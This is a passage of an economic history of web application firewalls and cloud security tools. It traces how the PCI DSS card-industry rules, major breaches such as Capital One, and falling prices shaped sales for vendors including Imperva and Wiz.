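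A web application firewall (WAF) sits between the visitor and the website and reads the contents of each request, including form fields and cookies. *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008), a guide from the card industry's PCI Security Standards Council, describes two ways to decide what to block. Under the negative model, the WAF blocks requests that match a list of known attacks, much as an antivirus scanner does with signatures. Under the positive model, the site's owner defines what an acceptable request looks like, and the WAF blocks everything else. Many WAFs combine the two, and some also check outgoing pages for sensitive data such as card numbers.

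The positive model can stop attacks nobody has seen before, but the owner has to describe everything the site legitimately does and update the description whenever the site changes. The Council warned that an untuned WAF might block large file uploads or text in a foreign character set. A virus scanner's false alarm wastes some of an employee's time, but a WAF's may turn away a shop's paying customer, so the owner has a reason to let the WAF record suspicious requests without blocking them.

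### Few buyers before 2006

Gil Raanan, who had built software for the Israeli army, co-founded Perfecto Technologies in 1997. The company, later renamed Sanctum, made the first WAF, AppShield. *Watchfire Buys Web App Security Pioneer* (Fisher, 2004) dates AppShield to 1999 and calls it the first product of its kind. AppShield read each page the site sent, noted the links and form fields, and blocked any request the page did not allow. For example, if a shop stored a price in a hidden form field, AppShield blocked any form sent back with a different price.

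AppShield was expensive and hard to set up. Dyck (2003) reports in *AppShield 4.0* that it cost $15,000 per protected server. The software could not interpret JavaScript, the code that runs inside a visitor's browser, so it treated links created by that code as possible attacks. It could also stop visitors from bookmarking inner pages. To create exceptions, the testers had to work through every part of the site by hand from a trusted computer.

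Few companies bought Sanctum's web application firewall. An undated profile, Information Age's *Sanctum promises application layer security*, reports that Sanctum had more than 150 customers after four years and $54 million of investment, or about $360,000 per customer. From 2000 Sanctum also sold AppScan, which searched websites for flaws so that their owners could fix them, and it put much of its effort into that product. Watchfire, which checked websites for quality and privacy problems, bought Sanctum in July 2004, mainly for AppScan's functions.

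In 2003, the research firm Yankee Group forecast that the market for web application security, a category wider than WAFs, would grow 65 percent a year to $1.74 billion by 2007 (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, *Growth Predicted for Web Application Security Products and Services*, 2003). The forecast was much too high. Another research firm, Frost & Sullivan, estimated that makers of application testing tools earned $165.3 million in 2007 (Security Today, *Frost and Sullivan World Applications Security Products Study*, 2009). Imperva, one of the leading WAF vendors, had revenue of $17.7 million that year.

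Help Net Security's *Increased Need to Protect Online Business Applications Set to Fuel Growth* (2005) reported that Frost & Sullivan still considered the WAF market untapped. The firm's analyst blamed vendors for concentrating on selling a costly product to financial firms, and said that many companies and even many resellers barely knew WAFs existed. He expected laws in California and Japan to help because they made companies tell customers when their data might have been stolen. Such laws make a breach more expensive for the company, though they do not require any particular control.

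Price seems to have mattered a good deal, because a free WAF spread much further. Ivan Ristic, who was responsible for the security of several web products, started ModSecurity as a hobby in 2002 and released the first version that November. It was open source, so anyone could use and change the code. One example rule from Feisty Duck, which publishes a handbook on the software, searches every field of a request for the tag that opens a script. If the rule finds the tag, it records the request, refuses it and returns a "not found" error.

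By June 2006 the research firm Forrester had called ModSecurity by far the most widely deployed WAF, with more than 10,000 customers, as quoted in Ristic (2006), *Forrester Research Q2 2006 Web Application Firewall Evaluation*. It isn't clear how anyone counted the users of a free download, and many may only have been trying it out. Even so, the gap between 10,000 and Sanctum's 150 is large enough to suggest that some website owners wanted protection but not at $15,000 a server.

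### CardSystems and TJX

In June 2005 it became known that CardSystems Solutions, which processed card payments for merchants, had exposed about 40 million card accounts to an intruder. In a complaint announced in February 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission said the intruder had used SQL injection against the company's website. For six years, vendors had been selling products to stop this kind of attack.

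WAF sales do not appear to have jumped in the second half of 2005, as they should have if incidents created the market. Less than four months after the CardSystems theft was disclosed, Frost & Sullivan described the market as "untapped". It reported growth but attributed it to vendors who had begun marketing to a broader group of companies in late 2004, before the theft was public. Imperva's revenue in 2006 was only $10.4 million, including its database security products. Without figures for earlier years, a modest jump from a very small base remains possible. Executives who read about CardSystems in 2005 also had no particular reason to think of WAFs, since the early news was about the number of cards and the Commission described the method only eight months later.

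The theft at TJX, the American retailer that owns T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, became public in January 2007. The company initially reported 45.7 million stolen account numbers, according to Credit Union Journal's *TJX Cos. Agrees To Pay As Much As $40.9M* (2007). The theft made card security a concern for corporate boards. Investigators traced the break-in to a poorly secured wireless network at a store, so a web application firewall would not have kept the thieves out.

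### Requirement 6.6

The first rule to mention WAFs was Requirement 6.6 of the card companies' Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), added in version 1.1 in September 2006. The standard applies to organizations that store, process or transmit card data, and it had required antivirus software since December 2004. American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it in the same month that version 1.1 appeared.

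Under Requirement 6.6, organizations had to protect their web-facing applications against known attacks in one of two ways. They could have all their custom code reviewed for common flaws by "an organization that specializes in application security", or install an application-layer firewall, another name for a WAF. The requirement was only a recommended practice until 30 June 2008, so organizations had 21 months to prepare.

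Code review found flaws that the owner could fix permanently, but it was slow and expensive and had to be repeated as the code changed. A WAF covered the whole site at once, including software whose code the owner could not change, but left the flaws in place. The Council later wrote that doing both would be ideal, but that it had allowed a choice because of the cost and complexity.

On 22 April 2008, ten weeks before the deadline, the PCI Security Standards Council made the first option much easier to satisfy. Organizations could either review the source code or test the running website, manually or with automated tools (PCI Security Standards Council, 2008). Qualified employees could do the work as long as they were separate from the team that built the application. In October the Council's revised guide for version 1.2 of the standard listed only the two methods that test the running website.

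Scanning is much cheaper than having specialists read all of a company's code, but it finds less. In SC Magazine's *Deconstructing PCI 6.6*, Trey Ford of WhiteHat Security wrote that automated tools alone cover roughly half of the 24 classes of attack listed by an industry consortium. WhiteHat sold website testing that included human checks, so Ford had a commercial reason to stress the shortcomings of both scanners and WAFs. The Council's guide also said that people using scanners must know how to configure them and interpret the results.

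Some vendors told customers that they had to install a WAF. The network equipment maker Cisco began taking orders for a new WAF on 1 May 2008, and a Cisco data sheet described Requirement 6.6 as a mandate to install one by 30 June. That was wrong, because the requirement allowed an alternative, which the sheet did not mention.

### How a contract became enforceable

PCI DSS is a private mandate, written by the PCI Security Standards Council and enforced by the card companies through acquiring banks, which handle card payments for merchants. As Computerwoche's *Visa USA adds financial component to security program* explains, these banks are contractually responsible for their merchants' compliance. Visa fines the bank because it cannot fine a shop directly, and the bank typically passes the charge on to the shop.

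The card companies had a reason to write such a rule that early buyers of antivirus software did not. When thieves copy card numbers from a shop, much of the cost falls on the banks that issued the cards, which have to replace them and cover fraudulent purchases. Those banks were members of Visa and MasterCard, so the organizations bearing the cost could change the shops' contracts without waiting for a legislature.

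For the first two years the standard had limited effect. Only 36 percent of the largest American merchants complied in December 2006, according to Visa figures reported in *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008). That month Visa announced rewards and penalties for the banks serving its 1,200 largest merchants, which handled about two thirds of its transaction volume. It offered the banks $20 million in incentives and set deadlines of 30 September 2007 for the largest merchants and 31 December for mid-sized ones. From October 2007, according to insideARM, banks could get Visa's best transaction rates only for merchants that complied.

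Compliance among the largest merchants then rose to 65 percent by October 2007 and 77 percent by the end of the year. Among mid-sized merchants it rose from 43 to 62 percent in about two months. These are Visa's own figures for compliance with the whole standard, and Requirement 6.6 was still optional at the time. They show that a rule may achieve little until it carries a deadline and a financial penalty. However, the TJX theft became public during the same year and may explain part of the rise.

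Visa began charging banks $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, for each large merchant that had not shown it complied, insideARM reported. AppShield for three servers cost $45,000 at 2003 prices, less than two months of fines. A WAF alone did not make a merchant compliant, but a merchant that met the other requirements had a strong financial reason to buy one. IAPP (2007), the association of privacy professionals, warned of fines of up to $500,000 per incident if thieves obtained card data, and noted that card companies could withdraw a merchant's right to take cards.

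Visa could also be lenient, because both sides of a contract can renegotiate it. *Visa Gave TJX Until 2009 to Get PCI Compliant* (Schuman, 2007) describes a December 2005 letter in which a Visa vice president agreed to suspend fines over TJX until the end of 2008 if the retailer kept working on its security. Thieves were already inside TJX's systems when Visa sent the letter. After the theft became known, Visa fined TJX's bank, Fifth Third, $880,000 and planned to charge it another $100,000 a month, according to eWeek. *TJX settles with Visa over computer breach* (Chain Store Age, 2007) reports that TJX then agreed to pay up to $40.9 million to the banks that had issued the cards. Visa suspended the fines it had not yet imposed.

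Total fines were small before the programme, at $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006 for all of Visa's American banks. An article for programmers on the website Developer Fusion, written shortly before the June 2008 deadline, said that there had been no major fines and that companies might not have taken the standard very seriously.

### What happened to sales

A 2007 Forrester forecast provides a fair test of the claim about mandates. Computerworld New Zealand reported that Forrester expected WAF sales to rise until the June 2008 deadline and then dip, because retailers would have complied by then. Forrester also expected makers of other network equipment to build WAFs into their products and push prices down.

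Imperva's accounts are the best public evidence on what happened. The company was founded and shipped its first web security product in 2002. Its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2011), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives its revenue from 2006. In the table below, product sales exclude maintenance, support and other services, and growth rates are calculated from the filing.

| Year | Total revenue | Product sales | Growth in product sales | Event |
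|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $10.4 million | $8.6 million | – | Requirement 6.6 published (September) |
| 2007 | $17.7 million | $14.0 million | 62% | TJX theft disclosed (January) |
| 2008 | $32.1 million | $24.3 million | 74% | Requirement 6.6 takes effect (June) |
| 2009 | $39.3 million | $25.7 million | 6% | Heartland theft disclosed (January) |
| 2010 | $55.4 million | $34.5 million | 34% | |

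Product sales grew fastest in the year of the deadline and almost stopped growing the year after. This is close to Forrester's forecast, except that sales did not fall. Imperva also tracks revenue plus the change in prepaid contracts, and growth in that broader measure slowed from 61 percent in 2008 to 27 percent in 2009.

The recession is the obvious alternative explanation, since companies cut spending everywhere in 2009, but the regional figures suggest it is not a full explanation. Imperva's 2009 revenue grew 14 percent in the Americas, where Visa had pushed hardest, and 48 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sales there started from a much smaller base, though, which made faster growth easier.

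Imperva told prospective investors in its share filing that a substantial portion of its revenue came from helping customers comply with regulations and industry standards. It said many customers bought its web products to comply with PCI DSS, and that looser standards could reduce sales. A company has reason to exaggerate such risks in a filing, to protect itself from lawsuits, but no reason to invent a dependence that would put investors off.

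The filing does not separate WAFs from database security, which customers also bought for compliance, so the growth cannot all be credited to Requirement 6.6. In March 2011, almost three years after the deadline, Imperva still had just over 1,300 customers, including more than 100 of the Fortune 1000. Hosting companies that used its products protected thousands more organizations, while other firms used rival WAFs, ModSecurity or testing. No single vendor had nearly the reach that McAfee had in antivirus software.

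Sales under a mandate did not make Imperva profitable either, and it lost $12.3 million in 2009 and $12.0 million in 2010. It spent $26.9 million on marketing and sales in 2009, more than two thirds of its revenue, so it still had to persuade buyers to choose its products even when they were required to act. Imperva kept growing, and its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2011 gives revenue of $78.3 million.

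The choice in Requirement 6.6 also sent money to the makers of testing tools. Frost & Sullivan estimated that their revenue rose from $127 million in 2006 to $165.3 million in 2007. IBM bought Watchfire, which by then owned Sanctum's products, and HP bought SPI Dynamics, another testing firm. Both markets were growing before the deadline, so the figures don't show how many organizations chose each option.

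### Buying a WAF to satisfy an assessor

Ristic made his living from WAFs, but he worried about a rule that would sell more of them. In *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*, Ristic (2008) predicted that most organizations would choose a WAF over a long and very expensive code review because it was "the less ugly choice", not for its merits. He also saw a small risk that companies would install the products without really using them. He noted that PCI DSS required continuous use of intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of an attack, and wanted the same for WAFs.

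He was describing a purchase made for compliance, and he wrote before the Council's April clarification gave buyers a cheaper alternative to a WAF. Some of the reluctant buyers he had in mind may have chosen automated scanners instead, which have a similar problem because a company can run a scan, file the report and fix little.

The rules on how to run a WAF were loose. An assessor checking Requirement 6.6 in version 1.1 had to verify that a firewall was in place "to detect and prevent web-based attacks". Ford read this as requiring blocking mode. But the Council's October 2008 guide recommended that a WAF be able to "allow, block, and/or alert" according to its rules, so an owner could argue that alerts alone were enough. The guide did say that installing a product did not assure compliance and that positioning, configuration, administration and monitoring mattered too.

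Cisco's WAF had a monitor mode, in which it watched traffic without blocking it. This let owners learn what normal traffic looked like before they switched on blocking, and ModSecurity was passive by default for the same reason. It became a problem when owners never switched on blocking. An SC Magazine article written just after the deadline reported that organizations often found that some pages did not work properly behind a WAF, and usually turned it off for those pages.

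The evidence on how many WAFs stayed in monitor mode comes from practitioners' reports. Sales figures don't measure this, because a vendor records the same revenue whether the customer blocks attacks or ignores the alerts. A badly configured WAF can also do harm, as when an attacker used one to get into Capital One's cloud systems in 2019.

ModSecurity's development is a small piece of evidence about what compliance buyers wanted. Breach Security, a WAF vendor, bought Ristic's business in 2006 and hired a team that improved the software considerably. But Ristic recalls in *The state of ModSecurity in March 2010 (Part 1)* (2010) that the company's business interests did not match those of the free product, and that the team spent more and more time on other things. He decided to leave in late 2008, mostly for personal reasons. So the most widely used WAF was getting less attention from its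 owner during the best two years for WAF sales.

### What the Heartland theft changed

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for restaurants and shops, announced in January 2009 that intruders had been inside its network. A federal indictment that August put the total at more than 130 million stolen card numbers, then the largest such theft known, and traced the theft to an SQL injection attack in December 2007.

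Heartland is a better test of the incident claim than CardSystems or TJX. The theft was enormous and widely reported, and this time the public learned within months that the thieves had used the attack WAFs are designed to stop. Yet 2009 was the worst year in Imperva's table. A landmark incident that could sell WAFs without a new rule should have made it a very good year. The recession and the passing of the deadline both hurt sales, so Heartland may have prevented a steeper fall, but any sales it added were too few to offset those effects.

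The theft also did not make the rule stricter, and the Council let merchants choose between testing and a WAF for another 16 years. The intruders had broken in six months before Requirement 6.6 took effect, so Heartland was not violating it at the time, and a WAF installed to meet the deadline would have come too late to keep them out. Heartland passed a PCI DSS assessment in the spring of 2008, while the intruders were still in its systems. Visa took the company off its list of compliant processors in March 2009 and restored it a few weeks later. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, campaigned for a different remedy, encrypting card data from the moment a customer swipes the card so that stolen data is useless.

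### Cheaper WAFs

Buyers of early WAFs paid for a machine or licence for each site and for staff to tune it. A cloud-delivered WAF removes most of both costs. The customer changes the site's address record (DNS) so that visitors connect to the provider's servers, which filter requests and forward the acceptable ones to the site. One provider can share its equipment and specialists among thousands of customers, and a rule written after an attack on one site can protect all of them.

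Imperva moved into this business through Incapsula, a subsidiary that started work in November 2009. In May 2011 Imperva (2011) announced a cloud WAF for small and medium-sized companies, with settings that its own specialists would monitor and adjust. The announcement listed PCI compliance first among the reasons to buy it. So the private mandate still helped to sell WAFs, now to firms that could not have afforded the original products. Imperva's subscriptions, which included its cloud services, brought in only $374,000 in 2010.

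Prices then fell so far that buying a WAF hardly needed a budget. AppShield had cost $15,000 for a single server. In October 2015 Amazon's cloud division launched a WAF at $5 a month for a set of rules, $1 a month for each rule and 60 cents for every million requests. A site with ten rules and ten million requests a month paid $21, excluding staff time.

Free code also helped lower the cost of making a WAF. The security company Trustwave bought Breach Security in 2010. In March 2011 it announced a more permissive licence for ModSecurity, which let other companies build it into products without publishing their own code. According to Feisty Duck, commercial WAFs then began to use ModSecurity's engine and the free rules that volunteers maintained. Makers of load balancers, the devices that spread traffic over several servers, could add a WAF as a feature, much as Forrester had predicted in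 2007.

Estimates of the market's size are hard to combine into a single series. ABI Research's *Sophisticated Application Layer Attacks Driving $400 Million WAF Market* estimated worldwide revenue at $404 million in 2014. *Web Application Firewall*, a later report from a seller of market research, estimates $8.4 billion for 2024, which would require growth of about 35 percent a year for a decade. The two reports probably count different things, and the later figure deserves little weight. Revenue also excludes free and bundled versions.

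In 2020, Forrester's *The Web Application Firewall Market Is Ripe For Disruption* called WAFs "table stakes in any environment" and said they had been ubiquitous for at least 15 years. The first claim is plausible for large companies, but the second would mean that WAFs were everywhere in 2005, when Frost & Sullivan called the market untapped. More likely, most large organizations adopted them in the 2010s, after the 2008 deadline and as prices fell. Without a survey that repeated the same question over several years, the date can't be narrowed further.

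### The end of the choice in 2025

The Council published version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022. It kept the old choice, renumbered as Requirement 6.4.1, until 31 March 2025, when Requirement 6.4.2 replaced it. Since then, organizations that take cards on public websites must have an automated solution that continually detects and prevents web-based attacks. Testing the site once a year no longer satisfies the rule, although other parts of the standard still require organizations to find and fix flaws.

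Kemp's *Is Your Business Ready for the New PCI DSS?*, a blog post by a maker of load balancers with a built-in WAF, says "You Now Require A WAF". This slightly overstates the requirement, as Cisco's data sheet did in 2008. The passage Kemp quotes gives a WAF as an example of a suitable solution, so another automated product could qualify, but most organizations will find a WAF the simplest way to comply.

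The new requirement arrived five years after Forrester had called WAFs table stakes, and a cheap cloud version had been available for even longer. It probably changed little for large retailers, but it matters more to smaller merchants that had relied on an annual scan. Kemp points out that the scan may have been quicker and cheaper than buying a WAF and training staff to use it.

Requirement 6.4.2 also partly addresses Ristic's complaint of 2008. The solution must be actively running, kept up to date and producing logs, so an unused WAF does not count. But an organization may set the solution to raise alerts instead of blocking attacks, provided that somebody investigates each alert immediately.

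## Cloud security tools, 2010 to 2026

### Who is responsible for what

While WAFs were getting cheaper, many companies stopped buying the servers that WAFs protected. They instead rented computing power and storage over the internet from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, where a customer can have a new server running within minutes. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, so it protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one machine among many customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, so it protects its data, decides who may read it and configures the network firewall that AWS supplies.

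How much security work the customer must do depends on the service. A company that rents a bare server must install security updates on its operating system. A company that rents only storage leaves that work to AWS, but still decides whether to encrypt its files and who can open them. Even a customer of finished software such as e-mail must manage its users' access. Customers are therefore always responsible for some settings, while the provider takes over much of the patching that used to go wrong.

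A single wrong setting can also do more harm in the cloud. In a company's own building, a database without a password was usually behind the company's firewall, so outsiders could not reach it and the mistake went unnoticed. In the cloud, the same mistake can open the database to the whole internet. The person who makes this mistake is often a developer who can create servers without asking the security team.

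Customers also often assume that the provider protects more than it does, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024). The provider's systems carry out whatever instructions a customer gives, and nobody at the provider checks whether they are sensible. The NSA had already called misconfiguration "the most prevalent cloud vulnerability" in January 2020 (Virtualization Review, 2020).

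Complicated controls make mistakes more likely, but simple controls don't guarantee good choices. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) examined storage buckets, the containers in which cloud customers keep files. Amazon's storage service, S3, offered more than 100 separate permissions, Google's offered 14, and Alibaba's offered three. Among public buckets whose permissions the researchers could read, strangers could add or delete files in 13 percent of Amazon's, 6 percent of Google's and 57 percent of Alibaba's, though the Alibaba figure rests on only 123 buckets.

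Sellers of cloud security tools often cite the research firm Gartner's prediction that 99 percent of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault. The target year was 2023 in some versions and 2025 in others. The figure is a forecast, not a count of incidents, and it is partly true by definition because the cloud providers wrote the division of duties used to assign fault.

### From checking settings to checking everything

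The customer first creates an account for the CSPM tool, typically one that can read settings but not change them. The tool then uses the cloud provider's application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs send commands to the service, to list the customer's servers, databases, buckets, firewall rules, and user accounts and their permissions.

Next, the tool compares each setting with a library of rules. One rule might forbid public access to any bucket that holds customer records. *Cloud Security Posture Management* (Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a rule that requires threat detection to be switched on for SQL databases. When a setting breaks a rule, the tool alerts the security staff and usually explains how to correct it. It repeats the check on a schedule because developers keep making changes. It can also sort the results by security standard, so customers can show auditors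 which requirements they meet.

A tool that reads only settings cannot show what is happening inside a server, which may have a correct firewall rule and still run a program with a known flaw. Vendors sold separate tools for this, called cloud workload protection platforms (CWPP), where a workload is a server or other running piece of software. Customers usually had to install an agent, a small monitoring program, on every machine. An agent can detect malicious software as it runs, but somebody has to install and maintain it, and a machine the security team doesn't know about will not have one.

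Some newer companies found a way to inspect servers without an agent. *Taking The Fight To The Cloud* (Harrison and McPeak, 2023), a review by an investment firm's research arm, describes how the vendor Orca copies a customer's cloud servers and inspects the copies. The tool can find outdated software without touching the running machine. But each copy shows the server at only one moment, and the tool cannot stop an attack in progress, so agents are still useful.

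Gartner named the combination of the two kinds of tool a cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP). Combining them makes alerts more informative. An outdated program matters less on a server that outsiders cannot reach, but if the server is open to the internet and its account can read the customer database, the three problems together give an attacker a way in. Separate tools would report them as three unrelated alerts, probably among thousands. Harrison and McPeak name alert fatigue, where staff stop responding because there are too many warnings, as the main weakness of the tools on sale in 2023.

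### Early vendors and open buckets

Companies were selling these checks before the category had a settled name. Harrison and McPeak trace the term CSPM to a Gartner report of May 2021, but Nguyen used it in October 2019, and the earliest vendors are older than that. The table lists these vendors alongside the storage leaks that became public in the same years.

| Year | Vendors | Storage leaks and warnings |
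|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Dome9 founded | |
| 2013 | Evident.io founded | The security firm Rapid7 reports 1,951 open Amazon buckets |
| 2015 | RedLock launched | |
| 2017 | Dome9 raises $16.5 million (April) | US voter records, Verizon customer data, medical records, US Army and NSA files |
| 2018 | Palo Alto Networks buys Evident.io and RedLock; Check Point buys Dome9 | GoDaddy and a partner of Walmart |
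| 2019 | | Capital One (July) |

Most of these leaks required no hacking skill. The owner had left a storage bucket open to the public, and anyone who guessed or found its name could download the contents. The 2017 leaks involved hundreds of millions of voter records, so they were arguably landmark incidents, though none became widely known to the general public.

The purchases followed quickly. Palo Alto Networks (2018), a large maker of network firewalls, agreed in March 2018 to pay $300 million for Evident.io, whose product monitored AWS and Azure accounts. In October it agreed to pay about $173 million for RedLock, which was founded in 2015, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks inks $173M deal to acquire cloud security startup RedLock* (2018). Three weeks later, Check Point (2018) announced it had bought Dome9. CRN's *Check Point Buys Emerging Public Cloud Security Vendor Dome9*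 reports an initial payment of $175 million for Dome9, which had 101 employees and had raised $29.3 million from investors.

Nine months before Capital One disclosed its breach, two established security companies had already spent roughly $650 million on the category. The breach therefore cannot have created the product or persuaded large vendors that it was worth buying.

The 2017 leaks are a more plausible cause, since the purchases came within a year and a half of them. But Dome9 raised its last funding round in April 2017, before the voter records came to light that June. According to Forrester's *Palo Alto Networks Acquires Cloud Monitoring And Workload Management Specialist Evident.io*, Evident.io was already well known among Forrester's clients. Dark Reading described the deal as part of a wave in which cloud providers and network security firms bought start-ups.

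The announcement of the Evident.io deal also suggests how vendors sold the product. Of the three customer benefits it lists, two are about developing and deploying software faster, and the third is continuous proof of compliance. A press release is not a reliable guide to why customers buy, but this pitch differs from the usual one for security. A tool that lets a company move to the cloud sooner can be paid for from the budget for the move, so it doesn't have to compete for funding with projects that bring in revenue, as security usually does.

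### The Capital One breach

Capital One, one of the largest American banks and card issuers, announced on 29 July 2019 that an intruder had copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada who held or had applied for its cards. The data included 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers (de la Garza, 2019, *The Next Generation of Cloud Security Startups*).

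The intruder, a former AWS employee, got in through a WAF that the bank ran on a rented AWS server. The security journalist Brian Krebs identified it as ModSecurity, the free WAF that Ristic had written. The bank had configured it in a way that let an outsider make it forward a request to an internal AWS address that only the server itself should contact, an attack called server-side request forgery. The service at that address issues temporary passwords for the account under which a server runs, and the intruder obtained the passwords for the WAF's account. That account could list and read the bank's storage buckets, which a filter for web traffic hardly needs to do. By de la Garza's count, the theft took three commands: one to get the passwords, one to list the folders and one to copy them.

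Nguyen, who worked for Bitglass, a vendor of such tools, wrote two months later that this was "just what CSPM is built to protect against". That is half right, because a CSPM tool with a suitable rule would have reported the excessive permissions, which were an AWS setting. But the fault in the WAF was in software on the bank's own server, which a tool that reads only the provider's settings would not have examined. Capital One was also better equipped to check its settings than most of the companies that vendors later urged to learn from its example. Its engineers had written Cloud Custodian, a program that tests cloud accounts against rules, and released it for free in 2016.

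In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. It faulted the bank for moving important systems to the public cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and for correcting the weaknesses too slowly. The fine came to about 75 cents for each person affected. The bank later agreed to settle a customer lawsuit for $190 million.

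### Whether the breach raised sales

Several people said at the time that the Capital One breach had increased or would increase interest in cloud security posture management (CSPM) tools. CIO Africa's *Posture management*, a reprint of an article for technology managers, reports that breaches had sparked interest in CSPM and that chief information officers considered Capital One a wake-up call. Nguyen used the case to argue that companies needed the tools immediately. De la Garza, who works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ended his post on the breach by inviting start-ups to pitch him cloud configuration products.

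All of this is evidence of interest, and much of it comes from people who stood to gain. Vendors want customers to worry, investors want start-ups to contact them, and Gartner sells advice on which products to buy. The managers in the CIO article had less at stake, but the one whose company, the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes, had bought a CSPM product talked about privacy laws and not knowing the state of the company's own accounts. The article has no sales figures.

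Good sales figures would be hard to find. The three early vendors belonged to larger companies by then, so their revenue was included in those companies' totals when separate figures would have been most useful. Cloud security therefore has no equivalent of Imperva's accounts for the WAF market.

The Capital One breach could also have reduced demand. De la Garza thought it was making banks more hesitant to move to the cloud, and he saw signs of a slowdown in financial services and critical infrastructure. A company that keeps its data on its own servers has no use for a CSPM tool. If he was right, the breach would have raised sales among companies already in the cloud and lowered them among those still deciding whether to move. The pandemic outweighed any such hesitation within months.

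In November 2019 Amazon released a new version of its service that issues temporary passwords, designed to block the method the intruder had used. The new version was free, but customers had to choose to switch.

### Wiz and the pandemic

The fastest growth in the category came later, at Wiz, a company founded in January 2020 by four Israelis who had served together in the army. They had sold an earlier cloud security company to Microsoft for $320 million in 2015 and stayed there for five years, during which Microsoft's cloud security business grew from nothing to $1.5 billion (Lev-Ram, 2025, *Inside the cybersecurity boom, strong team, and bold gamble that helped Wiz*).

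Wiz's first product secured only cloud networks. In autumn 2020 the founders showed it to Stephen Ward, then head of information security at the retailer Home Depot, who told them it was a bad idea. He already paid for many security products and wanted one that would replace several. The founders came back with a single tool that scanned a customer's whole cloud environment, across several providers, and Ward bought it. He later invested in Wiz, so he isn't a neutral source on its merits.

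Wiz says its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, rose from $1 million in February 2021 to $100 million around July 2022 (Wikiwand, *Wiz, Inc*), and reached $350 million by early 2024. Investors repeated these figures widely, but recurring revenue is not an audited measure. However, Google's accountants later studied the company's books before Google paid a price that would make little sense if the figures were badly wrong.

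Sanctum, which made the first WAF, had grown far more slowly than Wiz. Gili Raanan, a co-founder of Sanctum, ran the venture capital firm that was Wiz's first investor, and he advised Wiz's founders to go straight for large contracts.

Scanning without agents partly explains the difference in speed. A new customer connected Wiz to its cloud accounts and had an overview within minutes, whereas Harrison and McPeak say other tools could take months to deploy, even for large teams. Scanning without agents removed much of the fixed cost that the Gordon-Loeb model leaves out.

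It also eased the problem of judging quality that Anderson described. A prospective customer can connect its own account to a scanner, and if the scan finds an open database that nobody knew about, the customer has seen the product do something useful before paying. De la Garza had recommended this approach in 2019, suggesting that start-ups first offer a single scan with a report. Such a scan shows that the tool finds problems, but not whether the findings matter or whether the customer will fix them.

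Lev-Ram attributes much of Wiz's success to timing. The company started as the pandemic sent office workers home and their employers moved systems to the cloud to serve them, and every move created new settings that somebody could get wrong. Harrison and McPeak make the same point but with poor numbers. They report that public cloud revenue grew from $32 billion in 2018 to more than $400 billion in 2021, which would be a twelvefold rise in three years, and then by only about a fifth in 2023. The 2018 figure probably counts only rented infrastructure, and the 2021 figure every kind of cloud service. They also put spending on cloud infrastructure security at about $172 billion in 2022, but that is more likely the total for security of every kind, since De la Garza's figure for all information security in 2018 was $114 billion.

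Cloud use clearly grew, even though there is no reliable measure of how much. That growth increased demand for cloud security tools, in addition to the effects of incidents, mandates and falling prices, because demand for a protective product grows when there is more to protect. Demand for antivirus software grew for the same reason when PCs spread through offices in the 1990s.

### SolarWinds and Log4Shell

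Two famous security failures fell within Wiz's first two years. In December 2020 it emerged that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 organizations installed the update. The attackers then broke into far fewer of them, including nine US federal agencies, and in some cases moved from the victims' own networks into their cloud e-mail.

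The timing of Wiz's rise is only weak evidence that SolarWinds caused it. Wiz reported its first million dollars of recurring revenue two months after the SolarWinds news, but it had redesigned its product only the previous autumn and had little to sell before then. It had also announced a $100 million investment a few days before the news. A posture tool would not have blocked the SolarWinds update, which came from a trusted supplier with a valid digital signature. At best, it could have limited what the attackers did next by flagging accounts with too much access.

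Log4Shell is a better fit. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep records of events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text, sometimes just by typing it into a search box. The flaw was simple to fix but hard to find, because Log4j was buried inside thousands of other products and many companies did not know which of their machines contained it. Wiz and Orca sold tools that inspect copies of every server's disk, so they could search for Log4j immediately, even on machines where nobody had installed an agent. Large companies needed that ability in the weeks after the disclosure.

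Wiz's published revenue figures can't show whether that advantage helped it grow. Its recurring revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million in 17 months, an average of about 31 percent a month. At that steady rate, Wiz would have had about $15 million when Log4Shell became public and added the other $85 million afterwards, even if Log4Shell had made no difference. Monthly figures might show a jump, but Wiz has not published them.

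Investors put $250 million into Wiz at a valuation of $6 billion in October 2021, two months before the Log4Shell flaw became known. Log4Shell may well have shortened some sales negotiations, but it did not create the demand for Wiz's product.

### Requirements that named no product

No rule drove demand for CSPM the way Requirement 6.6 of the card industry's standard did for WAFs. The US government's main cloud programme, FedRAMP, dates from 2011 and requires cloud services to pass a security assessment before federal agencies use them. It regulates the provider's share of responsibility for security. Security vendors that deliver their products from the cloud also have to pass the assessment, and Palo Alto Networks announced a FedRAMP milestone in October 2018, eleven days after completing its purchase of RedLock.

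On the customer's side, general rules required federal agencies to choose and maintain secure settings for all their computer systems, including those in the cloud. The clearest requirement aimed at cloud customers came only in December 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian agencies to apply its recommended settings to their cloud services, beginning with Microsoft's office software. Agencies had to check their settings with CISA's own free assessment tools. Wiz had already been selling for four years, and the order created no obvious market for it.

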